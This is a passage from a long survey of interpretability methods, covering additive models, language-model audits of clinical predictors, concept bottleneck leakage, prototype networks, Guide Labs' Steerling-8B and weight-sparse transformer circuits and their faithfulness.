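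These proofs concern the worst case, so a program can still find Newton's law in a table of orbits, but users shouldn't expect a guarantee that it will find the best formula. According to Virgolin and Pissis, existing programs either search by rules of thumb, which may miss the best formula, or search thoroughly through a small part of the possibilities. A scientist who sees an odd term in a formula can't assume that the data require it, because the program may have missed a better formula without it.

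Additive models largely avoid this problem. Once the features and bins are fixed, the curves are comparatively easy to fit but hard to interpret.

### Pixels and word fragments

A curve is useful only if its feature means the same thing in every case, as age does. The brightness of a single pixel can mean different things. The pixel in row 100 and column 120 of a chest X-ray may show a rib in one patient and lung in the next, and may switch between the two if the same patient moves slightly. A curve for that pixel would average over these cases, so no radiologist could say whether it should rise or fall.

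Pair terms don't solve this. A modest greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features and about 1.26 billion pairs. Even if a model included every pair, each pair term would depend on only two fixed pixels, while the outline of an enlarged heart involves many pixels and can appear in different places.

Additive models have a similar problem with text. Giving each word a weight works for some tasks, because a word like "pneumonia" is informative wherever it appears in a medical note. But "pain" then contributes the same amount in "has chest pain" and "denies chest pain". A pair term for "denies" and "pain" would help with the second note but fail on "denies smoking, reports chest pain", which contains both words. Language models usually split text into even smaller pieces, and a fragment such as "ment" means very little alone.

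This is why the evidence on accuracy comes almost entirely from tabular data. Erickson and colleagues excluded image, text and sound datasets, including at least 16 collections of handwritten digits or letters, because specialised methods now outperform tabular ones on such tasks. The 2015 readmission model did use doctors' notes, but as summaries, so a separate step had turned the text into features before it reached the additive model.

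A neural network can learn this step, for example by turning pixels into an internal score that is high when the heart looks enlarged. An additive model can then use the scores as its features. The curves become readable again only if each score measures what it is named for, and the unreadable part of the calculation is now in how the features are computed. Models that compute their predictions from named concepts are an attempt to control this part.

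### Can a language model do the reading?

A language model might be able to read an additive model that has thousands of terms, too many for a person to read. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, convert each curve of an additive model into a list of intervals and values. They give OpenAI's GPT-4 one curve at a time with a description of the data, and ask first for the general pattern and then whether anything is surprising. Finally, they give GPT-4 its own summaries of the curves and have it describe the whole model. Because they send each curve separately, the method can handle models too large to fit into one prompt.

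The researchers first tested basic reading skills on 31 curves. GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly and identified the largest jump in 27 of the 31. It recognised 11 of 12 steadily rising or falling curves but also put 9 of 50 other curves in that category, though most of those 9 came close to fitting it. The older GPT-3.5 read only 3 of the 75 values correctly.

There is much less evidence that GPT-4 can find flaws. When asked about creatinine in the pneumonia model, it pointed out the unexpected fall in the risk of death above a level of about 5, and gave sparse data or more aggressive care for the sickest patients as possible explanations. A clinician rated the answer as accurate and potentially useful. But this is one curve, which the researchers had chosen, and the paper doesn't report how often GPT-4 raised a false alarm or missed a flaw. Although the pneumonia data have never been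 online, published papers describe them, so GPT-4's training data could have included descriptions of problems such as the asthma rule.

Two tests with altered models reduce the worry that GPT-4 was answering from memory. In a model of who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, the researchers swapped the values for men and women. GPT-4 reported the swapped pattern and called it counterintuitive. The researchers also turned every curve upside down in a model that identifies a species of iris, built from a dataset that GPT-4 had seen in training. GPT-4 again described the altered curves correctly. But in the part of its answer that the paper prints, it only recommended further checks and didn't flag as an error that the flower now had long petals instead of short ones.

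An earlier paper from the same group, *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (2023), reports that a language model could find surprising effects and propose repairs. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, point out that this work did not test whether the surprises hold in new patients, and they ran a much stricter test.

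Researchers trained eight models on roughly the first 11,700 patients in a large stroke trial, using four methods to predict two outcomes, and made three flawed copies of each. One copy predicted too little risk for a subgroup, another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third had an arbitrary jump. GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, then audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which had planted flaws. It could only submit invented patients and look at the predictions, without seeing any curves.

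| Audited model | Runs that found the planted flaw | Problems reported per run, all models |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 15 of 18 | 1.5 |
| EBM | 18 of 18 | 22.5 |
| Boosted trees | 18 of 18 | 19.0 |
| Neural network | 18 of 18 | 4.1 |

GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. All three misses involved the same flaw, the weakest of the reversed risk factors. The researchers had planted the flaws at random, so GPT-6 Astra couldn't have found them by recalling famous examples, although it may have known other findings from this much-studied trial. It did as well on black boxes as on EBMs, so an auditor may not need a readable model to find large flaws of these kinds.

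The flaws were easy to find in some respects. Most shifted the log-odds by about 1 or more for the patients they affected, and the prompt named the three kinds of problem to report. A program that Liu and Yang wrote to look for the same three kinds found all 24. They say their study doesn't show what a language model finds when nobody tells it what kind of flaw to expect. The Pittsburgh team faced that situation when it worried about unknown patterns in its neural network.

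False alarms were common. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check against the audited model, 60% failed the check. For most reports, passing required an average effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds. Most of the failures were real but small jumps or patterns that held for only some patients. About 15% of the checkable reports described something the program couldn't find in the model at all.

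Models without planted flaws received even more complaints than the flawed copies, averaging 17.3 per run compared with 10.0. When GPT-6 Astra found a planted flaw, it almost always listed that flaw first, which would help a busy reader. On the models without planted flaws, 21 of 24 runs still reported at least one problem, and in 11 of those runs the program couldn't find the first reported problem in the model. Some of the other complaints could be about genuine flaws, since nobody had checked these models for patterns such as confounding by treatment.

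EBMs received the most reports because their curves have many small steps. These EBMs had at most 35 terms. If the number of reports grew in proportion to the number of terms, a model with 4,456 terms would produce nearly 2,900 reports, and reading them could take as long as reading many of the curves.

Asking GPT-6 Astra for discoveries instead of faults worked no better. It listed 601 unexpected relationships in the models without planted flaws, and 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. After Liu and Yang removed the relationships that failed a check on the training data, 33% of the rest held, about the same as for an ordinary statistical search. A language model can therefore correctly describe a pattern that is only noise.

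Liu and Yang recommend that a program check each reported problem against the model before a person reads it. This would remove reports of things the model doesn't do, but it wouldn't show which of the remaining patterns are harmful, because that depends on how the patients were treated and what the hospital wants to use the model for.

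## Do models forced through named concepts show their shortcuts?

To get from pixels to features that a person can read, a concept bottleneck model predicts in two steps. A neural network called the encoder first turns a photograph into scores for concepts that people have named, such as "black beak". A second model, often a linear one, then predicts the answer from those scores. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) writes this as:

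image x → concept scores ĉ = g(x) → prediction ŷ = f(ĉ)

Koh and colleagues introduced the modern version in 2020 and tried it on bird photographs and knee X-rays. Each training image needs a label for every concept as well as the correct answer, so someone has to record whether the bird's beak is black or the knee has bone spurs.

A user can correct a wrong concept score. Suppose the log-odds that a bird is a crow are 4 × (black beak score) − 2. If the encoder gives a plainly black beak a score of 0.1, the predicted chance of a crow is 17%. A birdwatcher who changes the score to 1 raises that chance to 88% without retraining the model.

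Koh and colleagues also tested a shortcut by pasting birds onto backgrounds that matched the species during training, then changing the backgrounds for the test. The bottleneck models made fewer mistakes than an ordinary network, though they still made many. The researchers planted this shortcut themselves and measured its effect by accuracy, without asking anyone to read the concepts.

### How "grey wings" can mean "sea"

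Suppose a model has to tell gulls from pigeons, and its only concept is "grey wings". All the birds have grey wings, so the correct score is always 1 and gives no clue to the species. But most of the gulls are flying over the sea and most of the pigeons are in the street. During training, the encoder settles on a score of 0.95 for pictures with water and 0.85 for pictures with buildings. The second model computes the log-odds of a gull as:

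s = 100 × (score − 0.9)

This gives +5 over the sea and −5 in the street, or probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%. A user sees a grey-winged bird, a high score for grey wings and usually a correct answer. The screen shows nothing about water, yet the model will classify a pigeon on a beach as a gull. Correcting the score to 1, because the wings are certainly grey, makes the model worse, since s becomes 10 and the model classifies every pigeon as a gull.

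Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it, task leakage, as:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here *I* measures how much information one quantity gives about another, C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's version of it, and Y is the answer. Suppose gulls and pigeons are equally common and 99% of each appear in their usual setting. Identifying the species takes 1 bit of information. The true concept C provides 0 bits, and the leaky score Ĉ provides about 0.92. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) classes leakage as a kind of shortcut learning. In this case the concept display, which was supposed to reveal the shortcut, hides it.

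The risk depends on how developers train the two parts. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) lists three ways:

- *Joint* training fits both parts at once, so the encoder gets rewarded for scores that help predict the answer, whatever they mean.
- *Sequential* training fits the encoder first, then fits the second model to the encoder's scores.
- *Independent* training fits the second model to the true concept labels, so it never sees the difference between 0.95 and 0.85.

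Margeloiu and colleagues demonstrated leakage under joint training in 2021. Mahinpei and colleagues then found it under sequential training, where training doesn't reward the encoder for passing on extra information. Their model classified handwritten digits as odd or even using scores for only two of the ten digits, and it was more accurate than those two concepts should allow. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so a score for "is it a 4?" also carries information about other digits.

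### Do the remedies work?

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares leakage in four designs. Concept-task leakage is the extra information a concept score carries about the answer, and inter-concept leakage is the extra information two concept scores carry about each other. Both should be zero. The figures come from one training run per design.

| Design | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
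|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The concept embedding model represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. This was meant to recover accuracy that ordinary bottlenecks lose, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that the extra numbers tend to increase leakage. The energy-based model has almost no leakage, but that is because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A shortcut in that model would bypass the concepts, and the leakage score would still be excellent.

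The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1. In the gull example, 0.95 and 0.85 both become 1, and the signal about the background disappears. But *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* notes that some leakage remains even with these hard scores. With more concepts available, an encoder could score a black beak as present whenever it detects water.

Independent training also helps. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) included it in a comparison, where it produced good concept scores but less accurate answers. The paper proposes combining a training penalty on leakage with a final layer that learns a curve for each connection. On one text dataset, this cut leakage by up to 97% and raised accuracy by 8.7%, though the concept scores became slightly worse. On a news dataset, it preserved accuracy and improved concept detection by up to 50%.

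Another common solution is to accept that the list of concepts is incomplete and add a side channel that carries unnamed information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* points out that forcing such a model to use only its named concepts can make it much less accurate. It also describes the side channel as a direct route for leakage.

Even a bottleneck without leakage would reveal only some shortcuts. If "water in the background" is on the list of concepts, a large weight on it reveals the gull shortcut. Without that concept, such a model can't use the background, so inspecting it won't reveal that the data contain this pattern. Whoever writes the list therefore has to think of the water in advance.

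Participants in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2023) used such a list to remove concepts that should not matter to the answer, and the edited models did better on new images where the misleading associations no longer held. The researchers had chosen these associations for the test, so this is evidence that users can repair a shortcut, but not that they would discover an unsuspected one.

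### "This looks like that"

Prototype networks compare parts of a new image with parts of earlier ones, so nobody has to write a list of concepts. In *This Looks Like That* (2019), Chen, Li and colleagues trained one to identify bird species. It compares each patch of a photograph with stored patches from training images, called prototypes. It then scores each species by adding up the similarity of each prototype's best match, using weights specific to that species. The network can show which part of the bird matched which part of a bird in the training images.

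Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) adapted this to breast masses in *A case-based interpretable deep learning model for classification of mass lesions in digital mammography*. Their network compares the edges of a mass with prototypes of smooth or spiky edges, then uses the matches to predict whether the mass is malignant. Radiologists marked the relevant areas on some training images, and the researchers penalised prototypes that responded to other areas because they already expected the network to pick up irrelevant clues.

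The match a network displays may not reflect what a person would call similar. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) altered which patches the network matched by making barely visible changes to images. Ordinary image compression also affected the similarity scores. A user who sees two wings side by side can't tell whether the network matched their shape, their colour or a trace of compression.

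*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that lets users reject bad prototypes and retrain the network to avoid them. The method stopped networks from relying on shortcuts such as coloured squares that the researchers had added to bird photographs. The researchers also tested it on Covid-19 X-rays, where earlier research had shown that networks pick up clues unrelated to the lungs. As with the concept bottlenecks, the method corrected problems that were already known.

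### Concepts in language models

Text has no fixed set of parts to label, so designers of language models have tried several substitutes. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys these designs. CB-LLM combines named concepts with an unnamed channel and uses adversarial training to remove concept information from that channel. *Codebook features* replace the model's internal state with a combination of entries from a learned dictionary. This method needs no labels, but researchers have tested it only on fairly small models.

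A Backpack language model gives each word several fixed "sense vectors" and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of them. Its inventors, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), found that one sense vector of words like "nurse" carried much of the gender stereotype, and they reduced the bias by shrinking that vector. This is closer to a discovery than the image examples are, because inspecting the model showed where the bias was stored. But researchers had known for years that language models associate nurses with women, and Hewitt and colleagues were looking for that bias.

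These models are small. In February 2026 Guide Labs, a San Francisco startup, released a much larger one, Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. The company's announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), calls it the first interpretable model that can trace any word it generates to the prompt, to human-understandable concepts and to its training data. Guide Labs also has a commercial interest in the approach. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) presents a platform built on the model. Almost all the results below are the company's own.

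### How Steerling-8B works

Most language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, from left to right. Steerling-8B uses diffusion decoding. It starts with a block of 64 blanks, fills in several at once in any order, and moves on to the next block when all are filled. It learned to restore hidden parts of texts during training, so it can handle blanks in a prompt. This helps when a user wants to measure how much a word in the prompt mattered by blanking it out, because ordinary models have rarely or never been trained on text with missing words.

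Guide Labs needed concept labels for more than a trillion tokens, far too many for people to write. According to its technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a language model first wrote free-form tags for 44 million passages, producing about 14 million different tags. A program grouped these into 33,732 concepts, and a smaller trained model then labelled all 11 billion passages of the training text. The final model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, including 150 billion in a second stage meant to fix problems from the first.

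To check the automatic concept names, Guide Labs showed people each concept's characteristic words and asked them to name the concept. Other people then rated both sets of names without knowing where they came from. The automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average and the human ones 3.50. However, the people naming concepts judged 17% of the word lists incoherent.

Steerling-8B has a further 101,196 "discovered" concepts, which it learned without labels. Just before the model chooses a token, a module splits its internal state h, a list of 4,096 numbers, into three parts:

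h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, comes from the named concepts. Each concept has a fixed direction and a score between 0 and 1, and k̂ is the sum of the directions multiplied by their scores. The second part, û, does the same for the discovered concepts. The residual ε is whatever remains. The last step from h to the score of each possible token is linear, so the three parts simply add up:

score of token y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

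W_y is the list of weights for token y. Reading these weights resembles reading an additive model, with concepts in place of inputs such as age and blood pressure. After the second training stage, each token uses at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts, so a user could in principle read every concept's contribution.

The sum is exact by definition, because the residual ε is h minus the other two parts. Even a random set of concept directions would give an exact sum, with nearly all of h in the residual. The important questions are how much the named concepts contribute and whether their names are right.

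An earlier paper, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), describes the module without a residual, so every prediction has to go through concepts. Guide Labs later tested both versions on a smaller model. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about how situations continue, was about 31% without the residual and 36% with it, so the company kept the residual. Guessing gives 25%. During training, the company randomly switched the residual off part of the time to discourage the model from relying on it.

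### How much goes through named concepts?

Guide Labs reports that concepts account for 87.6% of the contribution to Steerling-8B's predictions, up from 85.1% before the second training stage. It calculates this as:

share = (|named| + |discovered|) / (|named| + |discovered| + |residual|)

The vertical bars make negative contributions count as positive. If the named concepts add 5 to a token's score, the discovered ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the share is 10/11, or 91%, even though the concepts cancel out and the residual alone determines the total. No evidence suggests that this extreme case is common. According to the release announcement, removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks, which is better evidence that the model relies mostly on the concepts.

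The 87.6% also combines named and discovered concepts. Morishige (2026), in *Can You See What's Inside?*, separated them for the sentence "Python is a popular programming language". Named concepts accounted for 7–18% of each token, and discovered ones for most of the rest. This is only one sentence, and another engineer might calculate the shares differently, but it suggests that the concepts people defined in advance play a minor part.

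The discovered concepts get their names after training. In *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs labels each concept based on the tokens that concept promotes most. The label is a post hoc explanation of part of the model. The concept does contribute to the prediction, but nothing in training tied it to that name.

### Are the names right?

*Steerling-8B*, a forum post about the release of the same name, objects that Guide Labs trained the concept scores to match labels. This could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. A general worry in AI safety is that a tool for inspecting a model may stop being informative if developers train the model to look good on it.

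The technical report answers part of this. The concept scores feed directly into the token scores, so changing a concept changes the output by an amount that anyone can calculate. Any contribution a concept makes is therefore causal in the last step of the calculation, which distinguishes Steerling-8B from a model with a separate explanation attached.

It doesn't show that the names are accurate, and Guide Labs acknowledges this. In the company's example, a concept called "sports" might also carry information about gender. The label would then be incomplete even though the arithmetic was correct, as in the grey-wings problem. The company's two main defences are to replace the model's scores with the correct labels for part of the training, as in independent training, and to penalise overlap between the named concepts and the rest, though the penalty detects only linear relationships.

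The labels themselves are loose, because they apply to a whole passage and don't show which words express the concept. The training program combines the scores p for the individual tokens into one for the passage:

p(passage) = 1 − Π(1 − p(token))

Three tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give a combined score of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The result is the same whichever token has the 0.5, so the model could match a "finance" label by activating the concept on a comma. In Morishige's test, the word "popular" strongly activated a concept associated with "popular" and "famous", but the top concept for "Python" was about data types in computer code, even though the sentence was about the language in general.

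Guide Labs found another mismatch between a concept's name and its effect when it tried to suppress a concept called "academic and commercial publishing". Subtracting it made words like "ISBN" less likely, as intended, but made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely, because the concept had been making those words less likely. The company now prevents this side effect by applying the subtraction only to words that the concept makes more likely.

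Most of the model also remains unreadable. Thirty-two layers of an ordinary transformer, the standard type of network for language, produce the internal state before the module splits it up. Suppose a bank used such a model to assess loans, and an applicant's name activated the concept "credit risk". The display would show credit risk as the reason for a refusal, which would seem proper. Steerling-8B can also estimate which words of the prompt mattered, and this might reveal the name's influence, but the estimate is an approximation, not an exact sum. Guide Labs says it doesn't claim the whole model is understandable.

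### What happens when the model gets bigger?

Guide Labs reports that concepts become cleaner as models grow. It trained small models with different amounts of computing power, fitted a curve to each of four measures, and used the curves to predict the results for Steerling-8B. All four improved with scale. The fourth, the error in detecting named concepts, came out close to its prediction. These are the other three:

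| Measure | Predicted | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of contribution from concepts | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Match between a concept's name and its top tokens (1–5) | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Overlap between named and discovered concepts (lower is better) | 2.19 | 1.55 |

This is encouraging, since a larger network could have bypassed the concepts in more ways. But the curves explain only 50–73% of the variation among the small models, and a language model, not a person, judged whether the names matched the tokens. More training also didn't always help. The overlap between named and discovered concepts rose sharply in the last third of the first training stage, and the second stage only partly reversed this.

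The company describes the loss of ability as a small, fixed cost that doesn't grow with scale. It bases this on small models trained with and without the concept module. Those comparisons are awkward, because the module makes up 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million and only 4% in Steerling-8B. For the full-sized model, the available comparison is with other companies' models:

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) | Average of seven tests |
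|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4% | 44.4% | 51.6% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 45.9% | 13.1% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2% | 17.4% | 49.3% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 65.4% | 48.7% | 60.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7% | 67.5% | 67.3% |

Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the average of the six models in the company's full comparison, all of which used at least twice as much computing power. Its average is higher than those of LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, but falls below both when the school maths test is excluded. The second training stage was partly designed to improve school maths. All these models are small and far behind the best ones of late 2026, so the results don't show how much performance a leading model would lose by using named concepts.

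### Can users control it through the concepts?

If the concepts do what their names suggest, turning one up should move the text toward that subject. Morishige gave the model the start of a sentence about renting an apartment, which it normally continued with location and amenities. With a concept for landlord and tenant law turned up, it wrote about unpaid rent and eviction. At higher settings, the text became repeated words.

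Guide Labs tested 72 random concepts after the first training stage. A language model rated how strongly the generated text expressed the concept and how well it read, each from 0 to 2. Turning up a concept inside the model scored 1.07 for expression and 0.97 for quality. Naming the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59, a better balance. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any strength the researchers tried.

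The company then trained the model to respond to such interventions by rewarding it for activating the chosen concept and using its characteristic words. The scores rose to 1.25 and 1.06. This training makes the interventions more useful for controlling the model, but weaker as a test of whether the concepts' names are accurate. A model that has learned to write about eviction when someone turns up the eviction concept may still use that concept differently when nobody intervenes.

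### Did anyone find an unknown flaw?

The most practical audit, Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), started from harmful answers that people had already seen. The company looked up the concepts behind instructions for weapons and self-harm, then suppressed them or copied in the concept pattern of a refusal. The share of dangerous prompts that got a harmful answer fell from 80% to 29%. A model that refused every request would score 0%, so this figure means little without the refusal rate for harmless prompts. The test shows that the concepts can help block bad behaviour, but the auditors didn't discover that behaviour by reading concepts.

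In the same post, Guide Labs traces harmful answers to training documents that it says shaped them. But the search returns passages that resemble the answer, and the company states in its technical report that it does not claim these passages influenced the answer.

Among the discovered concepts, Guide Labs found ones for British spelling, typing errors, broken characters, and the word "you" in six languages, none of which anyone had put there. These show what the model learned, but none is a flawed rule. There are about 100,000 discovered concepts, so a person spending one minute on each would need more than 40 working weeks to read them all. Even then, a concept with a harmless label could have a second meaning that the label leaves out.

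Steerling-8B had serious faults after its first training stage. Ordinary benchmarks showed that its general knowledge score had dropped by about a quarter from its peak and that it was poor at maths and code. An overall measure of overlap showed that its named and discovered concepts had become entangled, and Guide Labs found that attempts to steer it often had no effect. Guide Labs then compared the training schedule with the benchmark scores over time and traced the lost knowledge to the schedule, which hid too many words.

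## Can a transformer be trained so that its connections can be read?

Steerling-8B's named concepts appear only in its last step, after 32 ordinary layers. Weight-sparse transformers are an attempt to make the layers themselves readable by training a model with so few connections that a person can trace them.

### Why ordinary weights are hard to read

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in the text. Each place in the list is a *channel*, and a small model might have 2,048 of them. The lists pass through a series of layers, each with two parts.

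The first part, attention, moves information between tokens. An attention head computes a *query* for the current token, and a *key* and a *value* for each token so far. When a key matches the query well, the head copies that token's value to the current token. The second part handles each token separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the channels, applies a simple nonlinear function, and writes the result back to the channels through more weights. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's channels into a score for every possible next token.

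Training fixes all these weights, so anyone can look up how strongly a neuron reads a channel. But models seem to store more concepts than they have channels, which researchers call *superposition*. Suppose a model represents three concepts with two channels, as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A neuron that detects the first concept by reading the first channel also receives −0.5 whenever one of the other two appears. Its weight on that channel therefore affects its response to all three concepts, and the size of the weight doesn't show which response matters.

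*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives a real example. Anthropic researchers trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, then used a post hoc method to expand it into about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. After "ACETYLCHOLIN", the correct next token is "E". Yet the largest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output makes "utions" more likely, though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection does little damage because other connections outweigh it. A reader who started with the largest connections would find this one first, and might mistake it for a rule the model had learned.

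Deleting the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the model's loss by only 0.01. The helpful connections that remained still outnumbered the model's original parameters.

### Holding most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent this tangle during training instead of sorting it out afterwards. After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They keep all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, usually reaching the final number halfway through training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels.

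The models learned to predict Python code. They have one part with no zeros, a table of how likely each token is to follow the one before it. The table is easy to read, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

To see how a model does something, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a loop's first line continues with "in" or a colon. They then pruned the model to find a *circuit*, the part responsible for one task. Pruning gives each node (a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes a channel) an on/off switch. A search sets the switches to minimise:

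total = task loss + k × number of nodes left on

The number k is the penalty for each node that is on. A node that is off stays at its average value over the training data, whatever the input. The search's target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

Turning off parts of the model then showed that the circuits were both *sufficient* and *necessary* for their tasks. The model still did the task when everything outside the circuit was off, and failed when only the circuit was off.

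### How the model closes a string

Python programmers can write print('cat') or print("cat"), but the closing quote has to match the opening one. Gao and colleagues found a circuit for this with 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first layer, two neurons read the token that opens the string. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects that there is a quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
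2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The final token's query is constant, so it always looks for a quote.
3. The head copies the type to the final token. A positive number raises the score of a closing double quote, and a negative number raises that of a single one.

Suppose the match between query and key is 6 at the quote and 0 at ten other tokens. Attention converts each match m to e^m and divides by the total, so the quote gets 403/413, or about 98%, of the weight. If the type is +1 for a double quote, the final token receives about +0.98. With a hundred other tokens, the quote's share would fall to 403/503, or about 80%, but the result would still be clearly positive.

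Gao and colleagues also tested the claim that the query is constant by replacing it with a fixed number. This raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.000026 per token, while removing the query raised it by 0.000147.

The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 could serve other purposes, and some of the nodes have additional meanings elsewhere in the training data. The researchers understand well how these parts perform this task, but not everything else they do. Each of the three circuits they examined in detail took a researcher about a day, and they had chosen those three because they looked simple.

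### What sparsity costs

At equal task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code about as well. Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Longer training improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

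Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips do most of their arithmetic in units that work on solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these units can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the units that could skip scattered zeros. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones.

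They also struggled to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, from 2020, but consider it infeasible to train leading models this way. Leo Gao, who led the project, writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that sparse weights guarantee clean connections but come at "a terrible cost".

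### A rule that fails on long lists

Another circuit contained a rule that works on common inputs and fails on others. In Python, a flat list ends with one closing bracket and a list of lists ends with two, so the model has to track how deeply the brackets are nested.

The circuit first detects opening brackets. An attention head then spreads its attention evenly over the whole text, so it computes an average instead of a count. A second head compares this average with a threshold. In simplified form:

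signal = number of opening brackets / number of tokens

With invented numbers and a threshold of 0.07, the rule behaves as follows:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Signal | Predicted closing brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One |
| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 50 | 0.04 | One (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 25 | 0.08 | Two (wrong) |

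Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict two errors, then produced both in the model. It closed a flat list twice when a code comment contained unmatched brackets, and it closed very long nested lists only once. The long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability, so that flaw was not unique to sparse models.

This is the closest parallel to the asthma rule in these language models. Researchers read the mechanism, predicted that it would fail in certain cases, and confirmed the failure. It is also better evidence than most of the medical examples, because they could test their prediction directly.

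Still, the researchers already knew which behaviour to examine. The six channels in the simplified circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of their description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task. Testing the model on long lists would also have revealed the error, though perhaps not its cause.

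### Do pruned circuits match the model?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories and mostly reproduced the main result. On two language tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On a third task, only two of them did, and the difference was smaller.

Drori then checked the circuits for *faithfulness*, meaning how well they match what the model actually computes, and found four problems.

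**Pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task.** The real task was to continue sentences such as "when mia was at the park" with "she" or "he". In the nonsense version, the right answer was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The model had no reason to have learned this, but pruning still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task.

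**A circuit left out an important step.** In the full model, one attention head attends from the last token back to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every token. The head still works because its few remaining values respond strongly only to names, so the other tokens add almost nothing.

**Nodes changed their meaning.** One node in a pruned circuit signalled whether the first name in a sentence was female. In the full model, the node's activity at the end of the sentence didn't depend on that name, so it couldn't have been signalling the same thing.

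**Many pruned circuits followed a different rule from the full model.** In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person named. Drori pruned the model using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, so two rules fit equally well: match the gender of the first name, or choose the opposite gender to the second. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89% on these sentences and 81% when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Drori pruned it 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 of the resulting circuits did the original task well enough to keep. Many of those used the second rule and were almost always wrong when the genders matched.

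The last problem matters most for finding flawed rules, because anyone who read one of those circuits would report a serious flaw that the model doesn't have.

Pruning can produce such results because it searches through a huge number of combinations of nodes and keeps whichever gives the right answers. These models also rescale their channels to a standard overall size before the final step, so if pruning removes most of the activity, the rescaling amplifies what remains. When Drori held the scale at its original values, the circuits needed many more nodes.

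The criticism is limited because Drori set discarded nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues held them at their averages. Drori chose zero because it usually gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though they would take about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Drori also writes that the results show a flaw in the pruning, not in sparse training itself.

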